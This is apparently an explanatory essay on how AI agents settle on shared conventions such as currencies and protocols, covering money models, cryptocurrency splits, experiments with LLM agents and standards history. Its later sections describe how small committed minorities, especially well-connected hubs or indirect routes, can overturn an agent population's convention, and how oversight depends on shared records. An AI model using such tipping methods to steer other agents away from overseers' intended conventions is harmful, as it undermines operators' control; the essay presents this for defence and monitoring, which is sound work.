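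Trade becomes possible once people in one trade accept something they don't want. Fishers can give salters fish for salt, then give weavers the salt for cloth. Salt is then money, but either of the other goods could do the same job:

| Money | Who accepts it without wanting it | Their trades |
|---|---|---|
| salt | fishers | fish → salt → cloth |
| cloth | salters | salt → cloth → fish |
| fish | weavers | cloth → fish → salt |

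Storage costs can determine which good becomes the currency. In one version of the model in QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an online lecture with code, an agent gains 100 when it gets the good it wants. Storing a good until the next meeting costs 0.1 for salt (as we call it here), 1 for cloth and 20 for fish.

Suppose fishers already use salt as money. They hold salt about half the time and fish the other half. A weaver with cloth has to meet a fisher who is holding salt, which happens in one meeting in six. If the weaver took fish instead, any salter would trade salt for it, and one meeting in three is with a salter. Getting the wanted good is worth 100, so the better odds are worth a sixth of that, or about 17 per meeting, but fish costs 19 more to store than cloth. Weavers therefore refuse fish, and salt remains the only money. If getting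 the wanted good were worth 500, the better odds would be worth about 83. Weavers should then accept fish, and the island would have two kinds of money.

QuantEcon's lecture also repeats a 1990 experiment by Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent, in which 150 simple learning agents start without knowing which trades are useful. With a value of 100, they soon made the cheapest good their money, as the model predicts. With a value of 500, they did the same, although the model predicts that weavers would hold fish 29 per cent of the time. The weavers had not learned to keep fish for a later trade. They would have consumed any fish they received and gained nothing, so they never found out that accepting it could benefit them.

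People make a similar mistake. In *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, Duffy and Ochs (1999) found that experimental participants strongly favoured goods that were cheap to store, even when accepting one that cost more to store would have earned them more. They seemed to rely mainly on which choices had been profitable before.

Agreement is harder when goods don't differ in storage costs. Nioche, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination over a unique medium of exchange under information scarcity*, tested people and simulated agents who learned only whether their own attempts to trade had succeeded. With three equivalent goods, they could settle on one money, but with four, agreement was no longer assured. On the island, people in only one trade have to accept a good they don't want. With four goods, people in two trades have to accept the same one, and neither group gains unless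 the other accepts it too.

### Worthless tokens and taxes

A currency doesn't need to be useful for anything else. In *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993), the two economists returned to the difficulty of barter with a simpler model, and a rough version of the reasoning takes only a few lines. Suppose any trader has a chance x of wanting any given good. Barter works only if both sides want what the other has, which has a chance of x². Now suppose a share a of traders accept a worthless token. Someone who holds the token can buy whenever they meet a trader who has something they want and who accepts the token, which has a chance of ax. The token is therefore more useful than an ordinary good if

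$$a > x$$

If each trader wants one good in ten, barter works in one meeting in a hundred, while a token that everyone accepts works in one meeting in ten. If only one trader in twenty accepts the token, it works in one meeting in two hundred, so it is worse than barter and people will stop taking it. Universal acceptance and universal refusal are both stable, as in any coordination game, but here slightly more than a tenth of the traders is enough to move the group towards acceptance.

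At first nobody accepts a worthless token, so something has to get it past that threshold. In Menger's account, a good's ordinary usefulness gets it over the threshold. If 30 per cent of traders want salt for their food, salt is already above it before anyone uses salt as money.

Many historians and sociologists think that states led people to adopt a common money instead. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (Ferraciolli and Araújo, 2025) traces this disagreement to a dispute between Menger's school and German historical economists. The sociologist Geoffrey Ingham, a modern critic of Menger, holds that money is first of all a unit for recording debts and a means of paying them. According to this tradition, governments established money by demanding taxes in tokens they had approved.

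Menger objected that no historical record described a law or agreement that created money. His critics reply that his own account of money arising from barter has no better historical support. *Currency Emergence in Absence of State Influence* describes how players of the online game Diablo II moved from barter to a currency without a state. This shows that a currency does not always need a state to emerge, but the players had used money all their lives and already understood what a currency does. Language models are trained on text about money, so they resemble these players more than Menger's first traders.

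The threshold makes the two views easier to reconcile. If 30 per cent of traders owe taxes in a certain coin, they will accept it, and others can then accept it because those traders do. Taxes have the same effect here as the demand for salt. Menger also gave the state a role once money existed. He wrote that rival currencies within a country made trade uncertain and forced people to convert between them, which led governments to give some of them legal standing.

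Most AI agents work for people or companies that already owe taxes, wages and rent in a national currency. An agent might prefer another currency for dealing with other agents, but its owner would have to convert at least part of the income. National currencies therefore start well above the threshold.

### Thousands of coins and a few large ones

Cryptocurrencies come close to a test of what happens when anyone can issue money. They are digital currencies whose users keep a shared record of payments, called a blockchain, without relying on a central bank. Bitcoin was the first, in 2009. In 2025, the price-tracking site CoinGecko listed more than 17,000 coins, and people had created millions of tokens on blockchains in total. Yet Bitcoin made up roughly 60 per cent of the total value for much of that year. With a share that large, the effective number of currencies is below 2.8, no matter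 how many small coins there are.

Value is a poor measure of use, though, because many people hold Bitcoin as an investment and rarely spend it. Stablecoins, tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, are more common in payments. They were worth $305.8 billion in total in early 2026, and Tether's USDT made up about 60 per cent of this, according to Airre and Lijour's *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*. Circle's USDC was second, with about a quarter.

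USDT and USDC are both tied to the dollar, which makes this split milder than it looks. An agent that receives USDT can normally exchange it for almost the same amount of USDC. That can fail, as it did in March 2023, when USDC briefly fell below 90 cents because part of its reserves was in a bank that had just collapsed. But a seller can also accept both tokens and quote a single price in dollars, as a shop does when it accepts several credit cards. Agents could therefore agree to price in dollars without agreeing on one token.

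Network effects suggest that one cryptocurrency should win. Neil Gandal and Hanna Halaburda tested this in *Can We Predict the Winner in a Market with Network Effects?* (2016) by comparing exchange rates. If users were all moving to Bitcoin, it should gain on other coins whenever it gained on the dollar. For a long time it did not, and some smaller coins rose much faster, as one would expect if buyers treated the coins as investments and looked for the next one to rise. From April 2014, the pattern reversed and the data looked like those of a market with one winner. But Bitcoin's share of the total value of cryptocurrencies fell from more than 80 per cent in early 2017 to less than 40 per cent a year later, during a boom in new coins, and later recovered.

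ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues followed 1,469 coins over four years in *Evolutionary dynamics of the cryptocurrency market* (2017). Coins kept appearing and disappearing, but the number in active use, the rate of turnover and the distribution of market shares stayed about the same for years. A model from ecology reproduced much of this without assuming that any coin was better than another. In the model, new money mostly goes into existing coins in proportion to their current size, and occasionally into a new one. Differences in quality therefore aren't needed to explain the pattern, although they may still exist.

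Small coins survive for three reasons that have little to do with payment. Someone who buys a coin to speculate needs only a later buyer who will pay more, not a shop that accepts it. Launching a coin is very cheap because the software is public. If a launch costs $5 and one in a thousand earns its creator $10,000, the average return is $10, so people will keep launching coins even though nearly all of them fail. Exchanges also let holders convert a coin into Bitcoin or dollars within seconds. A coin can therefore keep its value for a while even if nobody uses it to buy anything. This means a count of coins greatly overstates how divided the payments market is.

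A new currency that should be an improvement can also do harm. In *Introducing New Forms of Digital Money*, Camera (2020) ran a laboratory economy in which participants could use plain tokens as money. When the tokens also paid their holders a small return, no stable money emerged and participants were worse off. Similar problems arose when the new tokens circulated beside the plain ones. This may be because people are tempted to keep a token that pays them, while a currency works only if people spend it. If so, agents that expected Bitcoin to rise would have a reason to pay with something else.

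### When one currency becomes two

A cryptocurrency's users have to agree on the rules that decide which payments count. If they stop agreeing, the currency can divide.

In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. In July, most users accepted a change to the record that returned the money. Others argued that the whole point of a blockchain was that nobody could rewrite it, and they continued with the unchanged record, which became Ethereum Classic.

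Bitcoin users disagreed about how many payments should fit into each block, the batch in which the network adds payments to the record. Some wanted to raise the limit with much larger blocks so that payments would be cheap. Others feared that only big companies could then afford to store and check the record. In August 2017, supporters of larger blocks started Bitcoin Cash. Some of its users left in November 2018 to form Bitcoin SV.

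People who leave a convention usually lose contact with those who keep it, but these splits were easier for those who left. Everyone who held ether before the split had an equal amount of each currency afterwards, because the two records had the same history up to that point. Exchanges soon traded the new coins, so holders could keep both or sell whichever they liked less. The minority only needed enough people to keep its record running.

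Still, neither split was close to even. By 2025, Ethereum Classic was worth about 1 per cent as much as Ethereum, and Bitcoin Cash about half a per cent as much as Bitcoin. Both minority coins had existed for years by then, which again shows that a coin can survive with little use.

When Ethereum split, a payment signed for one record was at first often valid on the other as well. A person who meant to send only Ethereum Classic could also lose the same amount of ether if somebody copied the signed message to the other network. A software agent would have had to know about the split to avoid the same loss.

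Stablecoins make later splits even more lopsided. Splitting a blockchain copies every token on it but not the dollars in the issuer's bank account, so the issuer must choose which copy to honour. Before a major change to Ethereum in 2022, Circle and Tether both said they would support only the updated version. If agents pay mainly with stablecoins, a few companies could largely decide which side of a split the agents end up on.

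### What language models say they would choose

In March 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a US research organisation that works on policy for Bitcoin and other digital money, published *Which money do AI agents prefer?* The study covers 9,072 answers from 36 language models made by six developers. The models chose Bitcoin in 48.3 per cent of answers, stablecoins in 33.2 per cent, and ordinary currency or bank money in 8.9 per cent.

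The most common choice depended on what the money was for. In questions about saving for years, 79.1 per cent of answers were for Bitcoin. In questions about payments, stablecoins led Bitcoin by 53.2 to 36.0 per cent. If two agents each picked a type of money for payments at random in those proportions, they would match only about 42 per cent of the time. Even then, two agents that both say "stablecoin" may mean different ones.

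Developers differed even more:

| Developer | Models tested | Average share choosing Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 51.7% |
| Google | 5 | 43.0% |
| xAI | 5 | 39.2% |
| MiniMax | 5 | 34.9% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 25.9% |

A third of the models came from Anthropic, which raised Bitcoin's overall share. If each developer counted equally, that share would be about 44 per cent.

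The results in Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models* don't support the institute's suggestion that smarter models prefer Bitcoin more strongly. The institute based this mainly on Bitcoin's rising share across several generations of Anthropic's models, but that share fell from 88.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52.0 per cent with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest intelligence score in the study, chose stablecoins 56.7 per cent of the time.

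The institute has an interest in the outcome. One of the study's authors previously directed policy at BTC Inc, a Bitcoin media company, and the institute's press release concludes that the findings point to growing demand for Bitcoin payment systems. The questions may have favoured Bitcoin without naming it, though this interest doesn't make the numbers wrong. According to Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, the prompt told models that they had no loyalty to any currency and should judge each by a list of properties that included censorship resistance and counterparty risk (the danger that a bank or other party fails to pay). Arguments for Bitcoin commonly cite both. One question about savings specified an option that depended as little as possible on any single institution, and another specified one not tied to any one country's monetary policy.

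The models also answered alone. They did not trade, lost nothing if a seller refused their choice, and had no information about what other agents used. Their answers are therefore similar to first choices in the naming games, which did not always predict what a group settled on. The institute acknowledges that the preferences reflect training data and do not predict adoption.

Some of the models' arguments could still matter in practice. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often pointed out that an agent is not a legal person, so a bank could freeze or refuse its account, whereas the agent could hold Bitcoin by itself. This argument is strongest for an agent with no owner, because an agent that buys supplies for a company can use the company's account.

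### Do agents invent money when they need it?

Most simulated economies don't test whether agents would settle on one currency, because their designers supply one. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), for instance, 100 agents trade for 26 simulated weeks with money that exists from the start.

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas first tested trade without a currency. Each language-model agent owned one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. Two agents on their own could swap goods, but in groups of 8 to 12 the success rate of barter fell below 50 per cent. This is expected, because in a group of twelve with random wants, the agent that owns what you want has only a one-in-eleven chance of wanting what you own. Most agents therefore need a chain of trades. A central planner helped only slightly.

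The researchers then let agents give each other IOUs, promises to pay later. An IOU becomes money when people other than the original lender accept it as payment. This did not happen, even though the models could explain in conversation why money would help. One possible reason is that no agent gains from accepting another's IOU until others accept it too. Every agent got what it wanted only after the researchers added money and an exchange for bids and offers. The researchers introduced the two together, so the exchange may have helped as much as the money did.

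Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied what makes agents exchange anything at all. They put six agents in a simulated world where each started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a little for every use of its language model. An agent that ran out of energy was eliminated. Agents could talk, vote and give each other energy, but nobody told them to trade.

In a world without work, the agents exchanged 83 messages and made no transfers. The researchers then ran 12 worlds with three cybersecurity tasks a day, each worth 14 to 34 units to the agent that solved it. Agents made 86 transfers in these worlds, although two had none. In 34 cases, the recipient had too little before the transfer to pay the next day's charge, and in 30 of those cases it paid the charge and stayed in the world. Some transfers were loans that the recipient repaid.

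In four further worlds, agents could still earn and transfer energy, but running out of it had no effect. They made only one transfer, compared with 41 in four matching worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for the tasks and sometimes promised them in return for votes, which is a form of barter.

Energy kept the agents running, so it was closer to Menger's salt than to a worthless token, and the agents stopped using it as money once it lost its use. But the evidence for this is thin. Of the 40 transfers that disappeared, 39 came from the two worlds that ran on GPT models, because agents in the two DeepSeek worlds had hardly made any. The experiment also included only one world without work. And since energy was the only thing agents could transfer, the experiment doesn't show which of several currencies they would have chosen.

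### What agents pay with

For one week, Anthropic let AI agents trade on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, according to *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*. They negotiated in ordinary language, without a set protocol, but they did not have to choose a currency because the employees already used dollars.

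Payments between programs mostly involve much smaller sums. In July 2026, the official x402 website showed about 75 million payments worth $24 million over the previous 30 days, according to 황 (2026), in *[크립토24] 에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다*. That is an average of 32 cents. Even if none of these payments were tests, the monthly total was less than 0.01% of the value of all stablecoins.

The token these agents used depended partly on technical details. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, early versions of x402 relied on a way of authorising payments that USDC supported and USDT did not. Agents therefore could not use USDT, the largest stablecoin, even if they preferred it, as Airre and Lijour explain. Later versions work with many more tokens, but sellers that set up their systems early may have little reason to add another.

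Laws can further limit which currency an agent uses. 황 notes that South Korea restricts giving a third party the means to access an account, and expects people to make financial transactions under their real names. An agent there may only be able to spend from accounts its owner can legally let it use, and those will usually hold won. Agents in different countries could then keep using different currencies for the same reason their owners do, and leave the conversion to banks and exchanges.

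## How can a settled convention be overturned or a split be healed?

No agent gains by abandoning a shared convention on its own, but conventions still change. A few agents can keep using a different one until the others adopt it, or a whole population can switch at once, by agreement or by order. Researchers have tested the first route on language models. The best evidence for the second comes from railways, mobile phones and chargers.

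### Why a stubborn minority can win

Suppose a large, well-mixed population calls a crate "blue", but some agents, called a committed minority, always say "P7" whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that makes the rest of the population switch. Committed agents have disproportionate influence because other agents sometimes copy them, while they never copy anyone else.

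A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each uncommitted agent uses the name that most of its last 12 partners used, and chooses at random if there is a tie. If 20 per cent of the population is committed to P7, about 1.2 per cent of the uncommitted agents switch to it in the first step. That makes P7 slightly more common and converts a few more agents, but each step adds fewer than the one before, and the spread stops before P7 reaches 2 per cent of the uncommitted agents. If 25 per cent is committed, 3.4 per cent of the uncommitted agents use P7 after the first step, 5.4 per cent after the second and 6.8 per cent after the third. Growth slows for a while but continues until nearly everyone uses P7. The tipping point for this rule lies between 24 and 25 per cent.

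The threshold exists because conversions rise much faster than exposure. When P7's share of meetings doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance that it dominates an agent's memory rises about twentyfold. The threshold also depends on memory length. An agent that remembers only its last partner copies that partner, so any committed minority, however small, would eventually win.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) found a lower threshold, about 10 per cent, in the minimal naming game with two names. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) gives it as 9.79 per cent when any agent can meet any other. In this game, hearing P7 in two meetings in a row is enough to convert an agent, whereas the 12-partner rule usually requires seven.

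When 5 per cent are committed, Xie and colleagues' equations settle with about 89 per cent of the population still using only "blue", 6 per cent keeping both names and 1 per cent converted to P7. The share using only "blue" is still 65 per cent just below the threshold but falls to zero just above it.

A finite population always switches eventually, because only the committed agents' name can last forever. Below the threshold, the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

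The threshold varies even among naming games. When agents differ in how committed they are, it can lie anywhere between 10 and 40 per cent, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).

### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. They played much the same face-naming game as Centola and Baronchelli's participants, with random partners in every round. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used another one.

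Five groups had a committed minority below 25 per cent, and all five kept the established name. On average, only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25 to 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted the new name. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched to the new name.

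The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the threshold was probably somewhere between them. Ten groups are too few to locate it more precisely. The result fits a model in which people choose whatever would have worked best over their last 12 or so meetings, the rule used in the calculation above. In large simulated populations, the model's threshold is 24.3 per cent. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not universal, since the threshold depends on memory and the social setting.

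### From one agent in 48 to two thirds

Language models vary far more. Ashery and colleagues started groups of agents in full agreement on one of two letters, Q or M, and then added agents committed to the other. In all four models, groups that started without a convention settled on M more often. That makes M the strong convention and Q the weak one. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each:

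| Model | Agents in the group | To overturn M (strong) | To overturn Q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the convention Q on their own. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a two-thirds majority of the agents was committed to Q.

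Weak conventions are easier to overturn because agents that share one are more willing to try something else after a mismatch. Each attempt gives other agents another mismatch to remember. Agents return to the strong convention after a few failures. Claude's equal thresholds fit this explanation because its groups had the weakest preference for M, settling on it in 26 of 40 runs.

The percentages are coarse, since one agent is 4 per cent of a group of 24. For three of the models, a minority counted as successful only if it won within 30 population rounds, so a smaller one might have won with more time.

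### Hubs count for more

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* extends these tests to simulated networks of 10,000 agents. On the network with hubs, the critical mass depended heavily on which agents were committed:

| Committed agents | Median critical mass | Their share of all contacts, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| hubs | 3% | 16% |
| chosen at random | 16% | 16% |
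| agents with few contacts | 35% | 17% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the network's distribution of contacts. The average agent has about nine contacts and the average hub has 55, so a few hubs take part in as many meetings as a much larger number of ordinary agents. The three thresholds are nearly the same when measured by contacts. The threshold seems to depend on the share of meetings that involve committed agents rather than on the number of committed agents.

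Results vary widely around these medians, depending on the model and the word. For hubs, the mean is 9 per cent, three times the median. On a network where agents have more similar numbers of contacts, the medians are closer together, at 6, 13 and 15 per cent.

Conventions were often easier to overturn on sparse networks than with free mixing, even when committed agents were placed at random. For a strong convention among Phi-4 agents, the median critical mass was 29 per cent with free mixing and 13 per cent when each agent had four contacts. A likely reason is that committed agents cluster by chance. If 13 per cent of agents are committed, about one agent in twelve has at least two of them among its four contacts. At least half of that agent's meetings are then with committed agents, and it can start a local patch of the new word that grows. With free mixing, every agent meets committed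 agents at about the same low rate. Llama was an exception, as overturning its strong conventions took a critical mass of 31 per cent on the sparse network and 24 per cent with free mixing.

### More than one rival

A single threshold can also make a convention seem more secure than it is, because it applies to only one rival. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight words for emotions, and did the same for colours, shapes and letters. In one pair, 3 per cent of DeepSeek agents could move the population from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent.

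The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on both the current convention and its replacement. A population that firmly resists one alternative may therefore give way to another, and may then be easier to move to the first. Such detours sometimes need fewer committed agents than the direct change, or make possible a change that no number of committed agents could bring about directly. They are rare, and fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate convention needed fewer committed agents in total. A small set of conventions appears on many of these routes, so a defender could monitor those conventions specifically.

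Flint and colleagues suggest that operators could use the same effect to move agents away from a harmful convention, but the agents may not settle on the intended replacement. In 3 to 13 per cent of simulations that withdrew the committed agents early, the population ended up with a third convention that nobody had promoted. The study covers only options with equal payoffs, and every population consisted of copies of one model.

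### When switching costs money

In all these experiments, switching means picking a different word, which carries no penalty. Xie and colleagues say their model suits cases like this, where a change of mind has little downside. By contrast, a company that changes its payment protocol has to pay for programming, security reviews and new contracts.

Suppose that being able to deal with the whole market is worth $100,000 a year to a company, that it plans two years ahead, and that adopting a new protocol costs $40,000. If a share s of the market uses the new protocol and the rest uses the old one, replacing the old with the new pays only if

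$$200{,}000\,s - 200{,}000\,(1-s) > 40{,}000$$

which means that s has to exceed 60 per cent. A committed minority of 10 or 25 per cent would convert nobody. The lucky streaks that drive tipping in the naming game would not help either, because a company about to spend $40,000 would look at the whole market instead of its last twelve partners.

The company could also add the new protocol and keep the old one. It would then reach the share s that it can't reach now, which pays if 200,000s is more than 40,000, or s is above 20 per cent. So a fairly small group that accepts only the new protocol could get everyone to support it, though the old one would remain in use until companies had a reason to drop it. A government or a large retailer could have this effect by refusing to buy or sell through any other protocol.

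Some studies do include resistance to change. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes a model in which people tend to stick with what they did before. A new behaviour never spread when less than 19 per cent of the population was committed to it, and always spread quickly above 25 per cent. This threshold is close to the one for people in the naming experiment, but inertia in such a model represents reluctance to change rather than money someone would have to spend on switching.

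Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, gave participants a growing incentive to abandon a norm but penalised them for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived. This suggests that groups can make their own conventions too hard to leave. Companies might do this by writing one protocol into all their contracts.

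### Moving 13,000 miles of track

If everyone switches to a new convention together, nobody has to switch first. In the 1880s, most railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, while the usual spacing elsewhere in the country was 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two met, workers had to move the freight to another train or lift each car and change its wheels. A few southern lines had already converted by 1885, and their competitors risked losing traffic to them.

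The remaining companies agreed on a date, and on 31 May and 1 June 1886 their workers moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track. They had driven many of the new spikes beforehand. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the standard but close enough for the same trains to use both. Narrowing a track is easier than widening it because the wooden ties are already long enough.

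The railways paid for the labour and for altering their locomotives and cars. They could coordinate so well partly because many belonged to a cartel that set freight rates. The economist Daniel Gross compared shipments before and after the change and found that much of the freight moved from steamships to railways, but total shipments and prices did not change. The railways seem to have kept much of the gain that competition would have passed on to shippers. Adopting a single gauge sacrificed little choice or innovation, since the two gauges worked almost equally well.

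### One mobile standard or several

Europe began the 1980s with several incompatible analogue mobile phone networks, and the United States had one. This reversed with digital phones. In 1987, a European directive reserved radio frequencies for a common digital system, GSM, and operators from 13 countries committed to it. American regulators let each operator choose, and four main digital systems came into use.

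Europeans could soon take a phone across a border and keep using it, and manufacturers could sell the same models in many countries. By 2000, Finland, Italy and the United Kingdom had more than 70 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, compared with about 40 in the United States. The common standard was only part of the reason. For example, American customers usually paid to receive calls as well as make them, which made mobile phones less attractive.

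Operators paid for the new networks and recovered the money from their customers, who also had to replace their analogue phones. Manufacturers without important GSM patents had to pay royalties to those that had them.

Europe gave up the chance to compare GSM with its rivals in its own market. The American company Qualcomm demonstrated a phone system based on CDMA, a method that lets many calls share the same frequencies, in 1989, after Europe had already chosen GSM. Operators in South Korea, Hong Kong and the United States adopted CDMA, and Europe's next-generation standard then used a version of it. If every country had required GSM, it might have taken much longer to show that CDMA worked. The drawback for American customers was that a phone from one operator often didn't work on another's network. Verizon, one of the largest operators, didn't shut down its last CDMA network until the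 end of 2022.

### One charging port

The European Union first tried to standardize phone chargers by persuading manufacturers. In 2009, major manufacturers agreed to support micro-USB, and over the following years the number of charger types fell from about 30 to three. Apple kept its own port and offered an adapter. A law passed in 2022 made USB-C compulsory for phones, tablets and many other small devices sold from 28 December 2024, and for laptops from 28 April 2026.

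Manufacturers had to redesign products that used other ports, and people with old cables and accessories had to replace them or buy adapters. The European Commission expected buyers to save €250 million a year, or about 55 cents per person, on chargers they no longer needed, and electronic waste to fall by almost a thousand tonnes a year. Apple and other manufacturers were already moving some products to USB-C, so part of any gain would probably have come without the law.

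Apple objected that a compulsory port would hold back innovation. The law leaves some room for new designs. A device can have a second port of the maker's own design, and one that charges only wirelessly needs no port. The Commission can also update the required standard. But a company with a better connector now has to persuade officials before it can replace USB-C in Europe and see whether customers approve.

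### Acting early or acting well

In a 1987 paper on standards policy, the economist Paul David described a dilemma behind such decisions. An authority can easily steer a market only at the start, when few people have invested in any standard, but that is also when it knows least about which standard is best. David called such authorities "blind giants". If they wait until they know more, changing the standard leaves many users, whom he called "angry orphans", with equipment that no longer works with anyone else's.

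In Arthur's model with identical firms, changing the hundredth firm's choice took a subsidy about a hundred times as large as changing the first firm's. But acting too soon is also risky. If the EU had made micro-USB chargers compulsory in 2009, it would have chosen a port five years before the first USB-C specification came out.

Waiting doesn't always make a convention hard to change, as the railway case shows. Southern companies changed gauge after decades of use, when it was clear which gauge most of the country had chosen, and the work took two days because the rails had to move only three inches. Because code is easy to change, authorities might likewise have more time to watch agent protocols compete, though this applies less to payments and permissions.

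### What governments are doing about agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far left the choice to industry. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that innovators could face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if agents cannot work reliably with one another and with other systems. The initiative supports industry-developed standards and open-source protocols, and includes research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April, and planned meetings about barriers to adoption from April.

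Identity is a sensible place to start. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) reports that companies lack a mature, common way to keep an agent's permissions and spending limits attached to it as it moves between systems, and that none of the main protocols provides one. NIST was still working on identity in the autumn. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST series on the subject, appeared on 27 October.

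The centre that launched the initiative, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had an unsettled year. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By 8 November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October it did put its name to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), but that guidance is voluntary and deals with agents that escape their operators' control, not with common protocols. The initiative has therefore produced consultation and advice, but nothing with the force of the GSM directive.

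Many other groups are writing standards at the same time, including the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintain many existing web and internet standards. This could split the field, but Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between those two than one might expect. Groups with similar names often work on different problems.

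The EU does not seem to have chosen a protocol for agents either. Its AI Act leaves technical details to European standards bodies, whose work for the Act covers areas such as risk management and record-keeping. Another EU regulation is closer to the GSM approach because it requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, with common formats across the Union. Lawmakers designed the wallet for people and companies, but agents might later use it to prove whom they act for.

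China plans its standards more centrally. In 2024, its industry ministry and other agencies set a goal of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. The plan lists agents as one subject, including their data interfaces and how several agents stay consistent with one another, but it does not choose a protocol. Chinese companies also work on international standards, as Alibaba does through the Agentic AI Foundation.

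A government can unify only the market it controls, and the standard it chooses may add to the number in use worldwide. When China introduced third-generation mobile phones in 2009, its largest operator, China Mobile, built its network on a Chinese standard, TD-SCDMA. Of the country's other two operators, one used the European standard and the other the American one.

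## Does human oversight gain more from convergence or from fragmentation?

Oversight is people's ability to see what AI agents do, understand it, and stop or correct it. Convergence usually makes this easier if people can read the shared convention and the agents don't all depend on the same software. The best argument for fragmentation is that it limits how far damage can spread, but this works only if the parts are actually isolated from each other. Who made a convention also matters, because several published conventions can be easier to oversee than one that agents developed among themselves.

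### Reading and joining records

The first argument for convergence is that it makes oversight cheaper. Checking what agents did requires reading their records, and each record format needs its own software and trained staff.

Investigators also need to match records from different systems. Suppose an order passes through a buyer's agent, a supplier's agent and a delivery firm's agent, and the wrong goods arrive. An investigator has to find the same order in three logs. If the logs share a format and an order number, one search finds all the entries. Otherwise the investigator has to match entries by time and price, and may be unable to tell apart two similar orders from the same morning.

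In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems outside the agents for linking actions to the people responsible, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. These systems depend on some convergence, since a company can't learn whose agent it has dealt with from an identifier that only another company can read.

The main objection is that a protocol specifies the format of a message but not its meaning. If two logs use "03/04" for different days, the combined record looks complete but is wrong, and an investigator may trust it more than a record with an obvious gap.

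A common format can also leave out what an overseer needs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents that cover events such as calls to a model or a tool. According to Forrester, these were still experimental in spring 2026 and did not record which company policy applied to an agent. There was also no common format for instructions to restrict or suspend an agent, so a company that wanted to withdraw an agent's access to a tool had to build the connection to each platform itself.

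Joined records would still help show who deals with whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* recommends finding this out as part of any safety assessment. On its simulated network with hubs, the best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 16 per cent of all contacts. Each meeting involves two agents, so watching these hubs would cover roughly 1 − 0.84², or 29 per cent, of meetings. Watching the same number of randomly chosen agents would cover only 5 per cent. An attacker also needs the fewest agents to overturn a convention when those agents are hubs, so a company with limited staff should probably watch the hubs first.

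Flint and colleagues found that large groups are more predictable than small ones, so convergence can also make tests more informative. Suppose a company splits thirty GPT-4o agents into three isolated groups of ten, and each group has a 72 per cent chance of choosing "African" over "White". All three groups would choose the same word only about 40 per cent of the time (0.72³ + 0.28³), so a test of one group would often be misleading about the others.

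### One flaw for everyone

The usual argument against convergence is that a flaw in a shared standard reaches everyone who uses it. Suppose ten systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. They could all rely on one standard and fail together, or rely on ten standards that fail independently:

| | One standard | Ten independent standards |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
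| Chance that at least one system fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

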